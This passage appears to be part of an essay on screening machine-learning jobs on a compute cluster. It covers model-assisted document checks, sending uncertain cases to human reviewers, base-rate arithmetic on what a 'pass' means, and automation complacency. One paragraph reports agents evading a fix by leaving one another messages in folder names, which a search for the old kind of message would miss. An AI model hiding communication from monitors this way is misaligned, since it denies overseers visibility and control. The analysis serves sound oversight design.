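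Models do better when the question has an answer in the text. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to extract information from clinical research documents. In ten trials it was fully accurate on the study's design and on the risks and benefits to participants, and 80% accurate on the aims and background. The pilot had one human assessor and did not test whether the model could judge the research. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* found that models gathered information about customers who order synthetic DNA about as accurately as people did, and much faster and more cheaply.

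The most dependable use of a model on a cluster is probably to compare documents. If the plan mentions downloading papers from the web and the tag is `outbound_network = "closed"`, a model can flag the contradiction. That would improve the tags without requiring the model to decide whether the experiment is safe.

### Sending unclear cases to people

The DNA screening study proposes that models pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. On a cluster, the reviewers' workload depends on how "uncertain" is defined. If the reader marks 5% of 20,000 daily jobs as uncertain, people have to review 1,000 of them, more than twice as many as under the broad hold rule.

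Reviewers also see only the jobs that the software marks as unclear. If it passes the insecure-code job as routine fine-tuning with high confidence, no reviewer sees it. A laboratory needs to send reviewers a random sample of these high-confidence passes too.

Human judgment varies too. Fukataki and colleagues note that Japan's clinical research ethics committees differ widely in how they assess plans, and that some of their comments are as short as "no issues". A reviewer may also be no better than the researcher at predicting what a new experiment will produce.

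Human reviewers can attach conditions to an approval. A reviewer who is unsure about a dataset could allow the first eight steps of training, ask for a test of that checkpoint and then decide about the rest. She could approve a search for dangerous methods on condition that only three people see the results. She can make these decisions without predicting the outcome, as long as she recognises that nobody can predict it and limits the harm if it is bad.

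### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure people depends on whether the check can detect the risk, but people may take a pass as proof that a job is safe. If 20 of a laboratory's 20,000 jobs are dangerous, a check that flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest passes two dangerous jobs and 19,580 harmless ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a job is dangerous from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

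If the danger instead comes from something unrelated to any field, such as what a model learns from a dataset, the check would flag 2% of the dangerous jobs, by accident, and 2% of the harmless ones. A job that passes would still have a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and the researcher would get the same green tick in both cases.

An automated rule can leave a laboratory worse off than no rule if colleagues stop checking jobs themselves. In an invented example, a laboratory has 20 dangerous jobs, ten with visible warning signs in their fields and ten without. Before the rule, careful colleagues notice half of each kind, so ten dangerous jobs get through. The rule then catches nine of the visible ones, but colleagues stop looking because they rely on the software, and 11 get through. Even a partial loss of attention can cancel much of the rule's benefit.

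OpenAI's repair of its package store in July covered less than people needed it to. The company closed the routes it knew about, removed the shared password from new jobs, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Tests of each change could have passed. But the day after evaluations resumed, agents began leaving one another messages in folder names instead of in files, which a search for the old kind of message would have missed.

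Better wording can reduce the problem a little. Instead of "passed" or "safe", the launcher could print what it did:

```
6 rules applied, none matched.
Not checked: what this dataset may teach the model.
Not checked: services your agent can reach indirectly.
The new checkpoint stays "unknown" until somebody tests it.
```

The last line matters most because a checkpoint marked `unknown` stays subject to the stricter rules even if nobody reads the message. People will stop reading the other three lines within a week.
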